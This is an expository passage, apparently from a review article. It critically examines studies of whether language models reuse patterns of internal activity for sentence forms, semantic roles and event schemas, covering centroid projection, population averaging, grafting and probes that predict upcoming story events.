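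These results extend the evidence for reuse beyond a single vocabulary. They don't fully rule out word-by-word matching, because a multilingual model may give "aan" and "to" similar hidden states, as it may for other translations. Dutch and English also put the words of this form in the same order, so priming between languages that order them differently would be better evidence for a construction rather than a word-class template.

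### Sentences with nonsense words

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) tested how much a model can recover when content words are missing. The researchers replaced most of the content words in English passages with invented ones, keeping the word order and endings such as "-ed". One passage contained "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a model translated as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair". The sentence alone could mean many things, but the rest of the passage narrowed the possibilities, even though it was also full of invented words.

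Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and podcasts. They used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. The translations' similarity to their originals averaged 0.59, compared with 0.43 to other passages of the same genre. The best score, 0.99, was for an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which the model had seen in training. Memory doesn't explain all of the results, though. On nine matched pairs of texts, familiar passages scored 0.69 and unpublished student essays 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

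Recovery got worse when the researchers also replaced auxiliary verbs and prepositions, or removed punctuation. On average, it did not get worse when they replaced every content word with "BLANK", even though this also hid where words were repeated. Function words and their arrangement therefore carry a surprising amount of information about what a passage means.

This is weaker evidence for sentence schemas than it may seem. The skeptic about priming already holds that models rely on function words and local order, and the nonsense passages retain both. The models can also use cues that have little to do with sentence structure. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas left the numbers 88 and 884 in a sports report, for example, and these probably helped the model identify American football.

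According to Lupyan and Yang, base models, which have only learned to predict text, cannot do the task, and only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do it well. A reasoning model could try out candidate words and check them against the rest of the passage, but Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that they have only a vague idea of the mechanism. Priming, by contrast, appears in base models without any instructions.

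### One pattern or many

Researchers disagree about what priming reveals even in people. Lupyan and Yang cite Nielsen and Christiansen's 2025 article *Context, not grammar, is key to structural priming*. Priming in language models is even harder to interpret, because different internal arrangements could produce the same probabilities.

A particular layer may hold a pattern for the double-object form that stays active after the prime and favors the same form in the target. Alternatively, no pattern may stay active, and GPT-2 could compare the two sentences afresh each time it predicts a word of the target, because its layers can draw on the hidden states of every word in the prime. Both mechanisms would produce the same priming effect, and the effect would not indicate which layer was responsible.

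Priming also doesn't show that a model uses one pattern for every instance of a form. PRIME-LM has 16 verbs that can take two objects. A model might have separate patterns for "bought", "sent" and "threw", with learned links between them, so that each makes the others more likely. To distinguish one shared pattern from many linked ones, researchers have to compare the hidden states of sentences that share a form, or change those states and measure how the predictions change.

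## Averaging the activity of sentences that share a form

One way to look for a shared pattern is to average the hidden states of many sentences that have the same form but unrelated meanings, then check whether the resulting pattern appears in other sentences of that form.

### Why an average should keep the form

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, used averaging to study the brain. They wanted to know how much of people's brain response to a story reflects grammatical structure and how much reflects meaning, so they needed a version of GPT-2's hidden states that contained only the structure. They treated each hidden state as a sum:

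h = f + z,

where f is the part that all sentences of one form share and z is the part specific to this sentence, such as its words and meaning. If the z parts average out to zero over all possible sentences of the form, the average of enough sentences approaches f. When the sentences are unrelated, the typical size of the remainder shrinks with the square root of their number. Ten sentences leave about 32% of it, and a hundred leave 10%.

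For every sentence in 27 recorded stories, the researchers generated ten others with the same grammatical structure. A program replaced each word with another of the same word class and grammatical function, which turned "not very happy" into phrases like "dimly so true". A second program corrected the grammar, and the researchers kept the sentences whose structure was closest to the original's.

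A linear model could use the averages to predict a word's class and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, but not its frequency or two measures of its meaning. It could predict all five from GPT-2's ordinary hidden states. The averages from the ninth layer also helped predict brain activity in people listening to the stories, in areas spread widely across the cortex.

In the equation, f contains everything the sentences share, which may include confounds such as length or the writer's habits. So to attribute an effect to form, researchers have to compare the average for one form with the average for another.

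### Centroids for form and meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, made this comparison in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They had Google's Gemini propose templates, which are sequences of six to ten word classes, and write sentences for each. After they checked the output by hand and dropped templates with fewer than five sentences, they had 2,098 sentences in 96 templates. The sentences about the weary traveler and the clever fox come from this set.

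Gemini or ChatGPT then wrote a "syntax twin" for each sentence, following the same template but with different words and a different meaning. Word overlap between twins averaged only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fox sentence is the twin of the traveler sentence.

The form centroid of an original sentence is the average activity of all the twins that share its template. For the twins, the researchers used centroids made only from the original sentences. If a centroid included the sentence being tested, removing the centroid would also remove some of that sentence's own words and meaning, and the effect would look stronger than it is.

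They built meaning centroids in a similar way, by averaging a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They tested these centroids with English paraphrases, such as "The rules must be followed with care" for "We must carefully observe the rules". Neither English sentence went into the centroid.

### Removing a centroid by projection

To remove the form from a sentence, the researchers subtracted the part of its vector that points in the direction of the form centroid. If X is the sentence's vector and S the centroid, the result is

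X − (X·S / |S|²) S.

Here X·S means multiplying the numbers at matching positions and adding up the products, and |S|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in S. If X = (4, 2) and S = (1, 1), then X·S = 6 and |S|² = 2, so we subtract (6/2) × (1, 1) = (3, 3) from X, which leaves (1, −1). This vector has no component in the direction of S, since its product with S is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The length of S makes no difference, so with S = (2, 2) we would still subtract (3, 3).

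Subtracting S instead of projecting it out could make unrelated vectors look alike. Suppose S is (5, 5). The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, and both are perpendicular to S, so projection would leave them unchanged. Subtracting S from both gives (−4, −6) and (−6, −4), which point in nearly the same direction. Acevedo and colleagues saw this artifact when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both a sentence and its paraphrase.

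A sentence has one hidden state per token, so they also had to combine these into a single vector. One method joined the hidden states of the last few tokens end to end (six for comparing forms, three for comparing meanings), which preserves their order. The other averaged them, which loses the order.

### Comparing neighbors

The similarity measure does not compare the traveler sentence directly with the fox sentence. Instead, it checks whether sentences that are close together have twins that are close together. Suppose the traveler sentence's nearest neighbor among the originals is a sentence about a farmer. The researchers look up the farmer sentence's twin and count where it ranks among the fox sentence's neighbors, with 1 for the nearest. They do this for every sentence, then repeat it in the other direction, starting from the twins. With N pairs of sentences,

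similarity = 1 − (sum of all the ranks in both directions) / N².

If the two sets of vectors are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2. The ranks in the two directions then add up to about N², and the similarity is 0. If every nearest neighbor is the same in both sets, the similarity is almost 1.

With about 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of about 300, and 0.4 means about 600. A template has about 22 sentences on average, so if form alone determined which sentences were close together, the ranks would average about 11 and the similarity would be about 0.99. A score of 0.7 is far above chance, but much besides form could also influence which sentences are close together.

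### Results for sentences with the same form

At every layer of DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between sentences and their twins was above 0.7 with joined tokens and above 0.4 with averaged tokens. When Acevedo and colleagues paired sentences at random, it was 0. Removing each sentence's form centroid lowered the similarity substantially for both joined and averaged tokens, though not to zero.

As a control, they removed the centroid of another, randomly chosen template. With averaged tokens, this had a smaller effect than removing the matching centroid at all layers, so the drop depended partly on removing the right form. With joined tokens, it had a smaller effect in the early and late layers but an unexpectedly strong one in the middle layers. The researchers leave the explanation to future work. One possible reason is that the centroids of different templates overlap there, since all of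 them come from short English statements. Until someone explains the effect, the middle-layer results for joined tokens are weak evidence for a pattern specific to each form.

The high similarity at the earliest layers also suggests a simpler explanation, that twins may match word by word rather than share a pattern for the whole sentence. "Traveler" and "fox" are both nouns, and early hidden states may already reflect this. Joining the tokens end to end lines up nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, which can make twins look alike. Averaging the tokens removes this alignment, but the average can still reflect how many nouns or articles a sentence has. Twins also have the same number of words, which the mismatched centroids don't control for.

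A classifier provides better evidence that the hidden states reflect more than the classes of individual words. Acevedo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the twins to identify a sentence's template from the hidden states of its last three tokens. It classified 85% of the original sentences correctly. The traveler sentence and "They were constantly monitored within the system" both have seven words and end in a preposition, an article and a noun, so a classifier given only the length and the last three word classes could not tell their templates apart. With 96 templates, an accuracy of 85% suggests that the hidden states of the last three tokens also carry information about the form of the earlier part of the sentence.

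The researchers then removed centroids from the test sentences and ran the same classifier. They repeated the test with two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The table gives the share of sentences whose template the classifier identified at each model's best layer.

| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Its form centroid | 10% | 1% | 1% |
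| Another template's form centroid | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Its meaning centroid | 85% | 82% | 86% |

The design accounts for some of the large difference between the second and third rows. The form centroid is the average of the same twins that the classifier learned that template from. Removing it deletes the direction that most favors the right answer, while removing another template's centroid deletes a direction that favors a wrong one. The classifier also wasn't trained on activity with the centroids removed. A new classifier trained on that activity might still detect the form, so these results don't show that projection removes all information about form.

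Similarity between same-form sentences was also about the same in the smaller models, and removing the form centroid lowered it in all three models.

### Removing meaning and removing form

Paraphrases showed a different pattern from twins. In DeepSeek-V3, their similarity was low in the early layers, where the different wording matters most, and high in the central layers. Removing their meaning centroid greatly reduced the similarity in the central layers, while removing another sentence's meaning centroid had less effect.

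Acevedo and colleagues then removed meaning centroids from twins, which barely changed their similarity in form. Removing randomly chosen meaning centroids had about the same effect. But removing form centroids from sentences paired with paraphrases considerably reduced their similarity in meaning, especially in the central layers, and removing randomly chosen form centroids reduced it less. Both smaller models showed the same asymmetry.

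The researchers suggest that removing form also removes information that contributes to meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. The templates also carry some meaning. The template for "We must carefully observe the rules" also fits "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". In all three, someone must, could or will do something in a certain manner to several people or things. Averaging can't remove the meaning these sentences share, and a good paraphrase preserves it.

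A second test of meaning gave a different result. The researchers checked how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three paraphrases closest to it. In DeepSeek-V3, this happened for 85% of sentences. Removing the meaning centroid lowered the figure to 66%, but removing the form centroid raised it to 90%. Removing the form centroid also raised it in Qwen2-7B (from 91% to 92%) and Gemma3-12B (from 55% to 64%). Perhaps removing the form centroid stops a sentence from resembling wrong paraphrases with a similar form. Whether removing form damages meaning therefore depends on how meaning is measured, which weakens the case for a general asymmetry.

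The two kinds of centroid together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the central layers. The rest could be form and meaning encoded nonlinearly, or other information. In Pythia-6.9B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training, the share for form peaked very early and the share for meaning built up later.

### What a word-class centroid leaves out

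Sentences with the same word classes can still differ in grammatical structure. In Acevedo and colleagues' example, "with a spoon" modifies "ate" in "I ate the mango with a spoon", while "in the plot" modifies "twist" in "I liked the twist in the plot". The researchers checked samples of all 96 templates by hand and found that each template mostly had a single structure. This makes the ambiguity less of a problem for their results, but it also means they can't separate a pattern for word classes from one for grammatical structure. Caucheteux and colleagues came closer to testing structure because they also matched the words' grammatical functions.

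The evidence for reuse is still fairly good. A centroid made from other sentences with almost entirely different words captures part of what a new sentence of the same form has in common with its twin. But none of these tests shows that the model uses what the centroid captures. Acevedo and colleagues measured similarities and classifier accuracy but did not change the hidden states while the model was generating text. A direct test would be to remove the double-object centroid from the hidden states of "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" and check whether the sentence still primes other double-object sentences.

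Word-class centroids also can't represent who does what to whom, because reversing the roles in a sentence need not change its template.

### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether hidden states reflect these roles. They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly perform the action. For each they wrote a passive version with the same roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version with the roles reversed ("The author saved the lawyer"). If hidden states mainly reflect roles, those of the original should be closer to those of the passive version than to those of the reversed one.

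They compared the sentences in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the largest of which has about eight billion parameters. For most of the models, they used the hidden state at the final period because it can draw on the whole sentence. In all four models, the original was closer to the sentence with reversed roles than to the passive. This was true of an estimated 95–100% of sentence sets in BERT and 77–91% in Llama 2. But 120 people who rated pairs of the same sentences for similarity judged the passive to be much more similar to the original than the sentence with reversed roles was.

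The models' preference may be partly due to wording. The reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer", has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Another version kept both the form and the roles but used near-synonyms ("The attorney rescued the writer"). In all four models, that version was less similar to the original than either the passive or the reversed sentence. Shared words therefore appear to matter a lot, and the experiment can't show how much of the preference comes from form.

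An overall comparison could also miss roles if only a few neurons encode them. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same roles. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 structures that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each structure appeared with both role assignments. The classifiers learned from ten structures and then judged pairs built from the other two, so a rule that worked only for particular structures would fail.

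Most of the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best used the fifth layer of GPT-2 and averaged roughly 63%. But its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two structures the researchers held out, and it was no better than chance for nearly 35% of the pairs. This looks more like a rule that works for some structures than a reusable pattern for roles.

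The researchers did find role information in attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's new hidden state draws on the other words. They tested only BERT, in which words can attend to both earlier and later words. The classifier for one head in layer 11 reached 79% using the attention between the main words of each sentence. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most of the structures.

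People gave a higher similarity rating to the pair with matching roles 70.3% of the time, but this doesn't measure how well they understand roles, because they didn't have to say who gave the milk. The test of attention heads was also easier in one respect than the test of hidden states, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant words, while the hidden-state classifiers had to find the roles in a single token.

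Denning and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states might encode roles at other tokens or in a form that linear classifiers can't detect. Later studies have found more role information than theirs did. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia articles, the largest with 57 million parameters excluding those for its vocabulary. They tested whether a linear probe could pick out the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" from a sentence, and scored the overlap between the probe's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. Probes on the trained models scored 36 to 45, while probes on untrained models scored 24 to 26. Training the whole model for the task gave scores of 45 to 66. The gap between trained and untrained models shows that learning to predict words adds some role information. But training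 the probe also adjusted the model's input embeddings, so the scores overstate how much a linear probe could read from an unaltered model.

Evidence from larger models is stronger. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested one model with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. It varied whether a person acted or was acted on, whether that person came first or second in the sentence, and which construction the sentence used. Linear probes identified the person's role almost perfectly, even for pairs of people absent from the probes' training data, so word order and familiar nouns can't explain the result.

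Dawlah and colleagues used newer models and a different task than Denning and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Dawlah and colleagues asked about one person's role in one sentence, and they trained and tested their probes on the same constructions. They found that role information carries over to new words. Testing the same models on constructions the probes weren't trained on would show whether it also carries over to new forms.

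## Averaging activity over stories that share an event sequence

Researchers can average neuron activity over stories as well as sentences. If some neurons take nearly the same values across many stories about buying and eating food, whatever the food or setting, those values may encode the event schema. Wu and colleagues reported such a pattern at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. This is the most direct claim that a language model encodes an event schema as a recurring activation pattern, but it rests on one small experiment. Much of the paper is about letter sequences and single words, and the relevance of those results depends on how closely a schema resembles a letter sequence or a word.

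### The reflection hypothesis

A listener hears words in a continuous stream of sound because the mind groups sounds that keep occurring together into units, or chunks. By analogy, Wu and colleagues propose that neural network activity also contains chunks. According to their reflection hypothesis, the hidden states of a well-trained network should follow paths that mirror the structure of its training data, so when a sequence recurs in the data, a matching sequence of states should recur in the network.

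They first tested this on small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a single hidden state at each step. The networks learned to predict the next letter in sequences containing ABCD. In the simplest sequences, ABCD repeated continuously. In others, it appeared occasionally among Es, or among random Es, Fs and Gs. In every case, the hidden states showed a pattern that recurred whenever ABCD did. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), an earlier preprint from the same project, describes its work on a simple recurrent network as a proof of concept.

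The researchers sorted each neuron's values into numbered clusters so they could compare states exactly. A state of five neurons might become the string 31202, and two states with the same string count as the same. A table linking strings to letters recovered the network's input perfectly on test data. The researchers also repeatedly merged neighboring strings that often occurred together, and the resulting longer units matched the recurring letter sequences.

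These results fit the hypothesis, but ABCD is not much like an event schema. The network receives the same four letters each time, whereas the stories about Maya and the sailor share almost no words. A closer analogue would be the sequences ABAC and GHGJ, which share no letters but both repeat their first letter in third place. A network with a reusable activation pattern for this arrangement would produce it for both sequences.

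Another result suggests that schemas may be hard to identify by averaging. When the right prediction depended on context, training created extra chunks in the network. For example, if B leads to C in one context and to D in another, a network needs two states at B to predict both correctly. A language model may likewise have different states for buying food in a bakery and at a market, if the difference helps it predict what comes next. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may identify a concept less well when a network has several chunks for it.

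### How population averaging works

Clustering every neuron separately takes too much computation in a large language model, so for these models Wu and colleagues used a method they call population averaging. It starts from a set of hidden states that the researchers have labeled as sharing a concept, such as the word "cheese" or a schema. A further method, unsupervised chunk discovery, looks for patterns without labels.

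The method averages each neuron's value over these hidden states. It keeps a neuron only if its value stays within a set tolerance of that average in every one of them. Then it measures how far each hidden state is from the averages, using only the neurons it has kept:

distance = (1/d) × sum of (value − average)²,

where d is the number of neurons in the whole hidden state. The largest of these distances is the chunk's radius. A new hidden state belongs to the chunk if its distance is no larger than the radius.

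Suppose a model has only four neurons, and three stories with the same schema give these values:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Story 2 | 1.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Story 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Largest difference from average | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the method keeps neurons 1 and 3. Story 1 has the average values on both, so its distance is 0. Stories 2 and 3 each differ from the average by 0.1 on both neurons, so each has a distance of (0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.005. The radius is therefore 0.005.

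A new story with the values (1.05, 3.0, −0.45, −2.0) belongs to the chunk. Its distance is (0.0025 + 0.0025) / 4 = 0.00125, and the extreme values of neurons 2 and 4 don't count. A story with the values (1.2, 0, −0.5, 0) does not belong, although three of its four values are exactly average, because neuron 1 alone gives a distance of 0.04 / 4 = 0.01.

The tolerance makes a large difference. At 1.0, the method keeps all four neurons and the radius grows to 0.345, so even a hidden state of four zeros belongs, with a distance of 0.3125. At 0.05, the method keeps no neurons, so every hidden state has a distance of 0. The radius is also 0, so every hidden state belongs.

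### What the method selects for

Wu and colleagues justify the averaging by the law of large numbers, under which an average approaches its true value as the number of examples grows. But as with averages over sentences, the result includes everything the examples share. If all the stories end with somebody smiling, the average reflects the smile as well as the schema.

The rule for keeping neurons is strict, because a single story can exclude a neuron. If a neuron is near 1 in bakery stories and near −1 in café stories, its average is near 0 and it fails any tolerance much below 1. This strictness is useful because the remaining neurons have similar values across all the training stories, as a reusable pattern requires.

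Neurons can also remain in the chunk for reasons unrelated to the concept. The tolerance is the same for every neuron, so one whose values hardly vary in any text will pass. So will a neuron that responds to periods, if all the hidden states come from the ends of sentences. Other neurons may pass by chance. If a neuron unrelated to the schema is within the tolerance in 80% of texts, it has a 1.2% chance of being within it in all of 20 unrelated stories, so a layer with 4,096 such neurons would contribute about 47. These neurons make the chunk look more specific than it is, although a test on new stories can identify them.

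To set the tolerance, the researchers tried 40 values, starting at 2 and making each 80% of the one before. They chose the one that gave the most true positives and the fewest false positives on the training data. The radius is the distance of the furthest training example of the concept, so the true positive rate on the training data is 100% at every tolerance. The choice therefore depends only on how well the chunk excludes the controls. If the controls lack both a schema and a purchase, a chunk that detects purchases will do as well as one that detects the schema.

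### The stories

For the story test, Wu and colleagues used 20 stories that followed the schema and 13 controls as training data, and another 18 and 15 for testing. They took the hidden states at the ends of sentences. Their slides list the steps of the schema as going to a food location, purchasing an item, going to an eating location and reacting. Wu and colleagues call this a sentence schema, but it is an event schema, because the stories share a sequence of events.

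The slides give one example of each kind of story:

| | Follows the schema | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The narrator buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. | The narrator takes a bite of a burrito from home, walks into the office and says hi to everyone. |
| Test | The narrator orders a latte at a coffee shop, sits down, takes a sip and loves it. | The narrator microwaves leftovers, eats on the couch and scrolls through a phone. |

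These controls are better than unrelated texts because they are also about food, and people eat in both of them. The training control even shares the phrase "took a bite" with the bakery story. If the other stories resemble these four, a detector that responded only to food or eating would label every story as following the schema.

But the controls leave out the shop and the purchase, so they also lack some of the schema stories' vocabulary. A program could classify all four examples correctly just by looking for "bought" or "ordered", or by checking whether the story begins with "I went to the". It could also count commas, since the schema stories have four each and the controls have one and two.

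The chunk may also be detecting a pleasant ending. The bakery story ends with a smile and the coffee-shop story with the narrator loving the drink, while the controls end with a greeting and a phone. The schema requires only a reaction, so the sailor's grimace at his salty noodles should fit it as well as the smile does.

Neither control contains the schema's events in a different order. A model could encode that a story includes a shop, a purchase and some enjoyment without encoding their order, in which case the chunk would detect a set of events rather than a sequence.

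### One pattern for the whole schema

Population averaging produces one average, one set of neurons and one radius for each concept. Here the concept is the whole schema, so the experiment tests for a single pattern rather than separate ones for the purchase and the meal. Each example describes the entire sequence in one sentence, so all the events have happened by the end of it.

A pattern at that point could mean that somebody has bought and eaten food. Such a summary of the story could help predict what comes afterwards. To predict the next event within the schema, a model also needs to represent how far the story has got. After someone buys the muffin, the model should predict that they will bite into it rather than make another purchase. The brain study of restaurant and airport stories, by contrast, kept a separate pattern for each event.

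A single pattern would also be hard to find in longer stories. If Maya's visit to the bakery takes four sentences, the hidden states at the end of each sentence should differ, because the model has to predict a different continuation each time. Averaging them would keep only the neurons whose activity stays the same throughout the visit. Those neurons would be more likely to encode the topic, or the bakery as a setting, than the order of events.

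### How much the test set can show

Wu and colleagues graph the accuracy for each layer but do not give the numbers in the text. The test set has only 33 stories, which limits what those numbers could show. Labeling every story as consistent with the schema would get 18 of 33 right, or 55%. The food detector described above would score the same, so a result well above 55% would be evidence that the chunk responds to more than food.

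Suppose a layer got 27 of the 33 right, or 82%. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which stories were tested, would run from about 66% to 91%. That range excludes 55% but is wide enough to include both mediocre and very good detectors. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 90%.

Comparing many layers also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. A detector that guessed at random would get at least 22 stories right about 4% of the time. The version of Llama 3 that Wu and colleagues examined has 32 layers. If each layer guessed independently, at least one of them would reach 22 about 73% of the time. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real figure would be lower, but the best layer's score would still overstate its accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer with one set of stories and reporting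 its accuracy on another.

More stories of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the confounds. A detector for purchases could get all 33 stories right, or 3,300, so the missing controls are a more serious weakness than the small sample.

The test involves some transfer. A chunk found partly from a story about a muffin in a park also has to fit a story about a latte in a coffee shop, so it can't consist only of a response to muffins. But all the examples are about food, and the test covers only one schema. The pattern may be a response to purchases in general, to food purchases, or to the way the writer of these stories describes a pleasant outing.

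### Grafting and freezing

In the paper, the researchers also changed a network's activity. In grafting, they replaced the current values of a chunk's neurons with the values for another input or concept. In the recurrent networks, they started after the network had read E and then A and was about to predict B. They replaced its hidden state with the one for A, B or C and supplied B, C or D, respectively, as the next letter. The network then predicted C, D or E, continuing from its new place in the sequence.

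This evidence is weaker than it seems because when ABCD appears among Es, each of its letters has only one possible successor. A network that used only the latest letter, and not its hidden state, would still predict C after B.

Another experiment used grafting to help a network learn. Two identical networks first learned the "words" ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, separated by Es. They then trained on ABCDLMN, which joins the first word to the end of the third. The network that trained without help got worse at first. In the other network, whenever the input reached D, the researchers grafted in the state for J followed by K, so that L came next. This network learned the new word faster.

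In the second experiment, a state from one word was useful in another, but the researchers had to graft it in. Without grafting, the network struggled to combine the two words even though it had learned both. A recurring pattern in a network's activity therefore does not guarantee that the network will reuse it in a new combination.

Wu and colleagues grafted chunks for single words in language models, which tests whether a pattern is enough to bring up a concept. Without a graft, Llama 3 answered "Hello, how are you doing?" by introducing itself as a young law student. With the chunk for "cake" in place, it wrote about cake and sweetness, and with the chunk for "cheese" it wrote about cheese. They report that grafting works for many concepts and types of question. They also tried freezing word chunks, holding the chunk's neurons fixed so that they can't respond normally to the text. Freezing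 can test whether the model needs those neurons for the concept.

Wu and colleagues conclude in their online summary that chunks influence the computation and are not merely correlated with concepts. The cake and cheese results support this for words. The paper doesn't report grafting or freezing the schema chunk, so the claim has no direct support for event schemas.

The results for words are also a poor guide to what a schema chunk would do. The chunk for "cake" may simply raise the score of the token "cake", and once that word is in the text, a language model will keep writing about cake. A schema has no single corresponding word. Changing a schema chunk would have to affect which event comes next, and the words for that event would depend on whether the story was about a muffin or noodles.

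A recurrent network's hidden state is its only memory of the sequence, so replacing that state replaces everything the network has retained. A transformer can also draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens. If researchers replaced the state after "bought a muffin", the model could still recover the purchase from those earlier states. If replacing the state had no effect, that would therefore not prove that the model doesn't use the pattern.

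### A test that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a set of stories that have the same events in two sensible orders and end with the same sentence. Stories about buying shoes would work, since a customer can put the shoes on before or after buying them.

The table shows how three detectors should respond to stories about a courier, each followed by "Then he went back to his van". The first responds to any purchase and the second to any sign of pleasure. The third responds when someone goes to a shop, buys something, uses it and reacts, in that order.

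| Story | Purchase detector | Pleasure detector | Schema detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| He enters a shoe shop, buys boots, puts them on and grins. | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| He enters a shoe shop, puts on boots, grins and buys them. | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| He enters a shoe shop, buys boots, puts them on and winces. | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| He borrows his brother's boots, puts them on and grins. | Silent | Fires | Silent |

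Only the second story distinguishes the schema detector from the purchase detector. The controls in the slides include no similar story. To test the detector on such a story, researchers would have to keep the neurons, averages and radius from the food stories, because refitting the chunk to stories about boots could produce a different detector.

The design needs to cross topic with order, using stories about both food and boots. If the chunk responded correctly to event order in new food stories but not to any boot stories, the model might still have an event schema for buying and eating food. Schank and Abelson's scripts were specific to situations in this way. If the chunk responded correctly to both topics, the model would have a more abstract schema. If it responded to every purchase regardless of order, the reported pattern would not be an event schema.

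Grafting could then show whether the model uses the chunk. Suppose a story has reached "I went to the bakery." If the chunk represents a completed visit and the model uses it, grafting it in should make the story move on, with the narrator catching a bus or going back to work. If the next sentence only mentioned more pastries, the chunk would be acting as a topic. Making a random change of the same size to the model's activity would show how often the story moves on without the chunk.

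## Reading story structure from hidden states

Wu and colleagues tested one schema on 33 short stories. Other researchers have trained probes on larger or better-matched sets of texts to predict what kind of event comes next, whether a story contradicts itself, whether two stories are analogous, or how happy or sad a story is. These properties are not event schemas, but a model that encoded event schemas would probably have to encode some of them too.

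### What a probe's accuracy establishes

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain any information about the story that the text lacks. If the hidden state after "pays for a cheese roll" indicates that Maya now has something to eat, the words do too. The model can only put this information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe can't infer who has the roll from a list of words, but it can read the answer from the hidden state if the model has already computed it.

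A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a text-only baseline. Even a probe that beats the baseline may have combined unrelated patterns, such as those for conversation, family and quarrels, into a category of social events that the model itself doesn't have.

### Predicting the next event

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, from October 2026, has the most thorough comparison with text. The researchers gave four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked the main events, 23,355 in total or about 12 per story. It gave each event at least one of three labels:

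- internal, for a change in a character's thoughts, feelings or motives
- social, for a change in the relations between characters
- world-state, for a change in the world around them, including who has what.

The sailor buying his noodles is a world-state event, while making friends with the stallholder would be a social one. The labels don't depend on the plot, so researchers can compare stories about different things. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories. A majority accepted 91.9% of the events that GPT-6 Sol had marked, but only 28.6% of passages with minor actions and 4.9% of passages with description or background.

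For each model, the researchers trained probes on 300 stories, chose the probes' settings using another 100, and tested them on the last 100. A probe receives the hidden state at the end of one event and predicts whether the next event will be, for example, social. Other probes make the same kind of prediction about later events. The model computes the hidden state before it writes any of these events, and it picks each word partly at random, so no probe could be right every time.

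The researchers scored the probes by average precision. Suppose two of five event endings are followed by a social event, and the probe ranks these two first and third by confidence. Precision, the share of endings ranked so far that are followed by a social event, is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third. Average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83. Ranking the endings at random would score roughly the share of all endings that are followed by a social event.

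The table gives the scores for predicting the next event, averaged over the three labels. The text-only predictors received the same stories, cut off at exactly the same point. Three of these predictors used embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate Google model produces to represent a text.

| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
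| Embedding of the whole story so far | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average embedding of the story's parts | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
| Length of the story so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| The same guess every time | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

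Probes on the hidden states predict much better than the constant guess, but a predictor given only the number of sentences and tokens written so far achieves 25% to 42% of that gain. Part of what the probes detect could be position in the story, since one model's stories may tend to have certain kinds of events near the beginning and others near the end.

The hidden states still beat every text-only predictor in the table. The researchers tested the lead over the first two kinds of embedding and found it significant in all four models. The lead over the best text-only predictor ranges from 0.034 (Qwen) to 0.081 (Gemma), much smaller than the lead over a constant guess.

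The lead disappears for events further ahead. From the third event ahead to the eleventh, the better of the two main text predictors scored higher than Gemma's hidden states. The probes did significantly better than the constant guess for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma plans nine events ahead. A character who has just lost her brother will probably have more internal events for some time, and any reader can tell this from the text.

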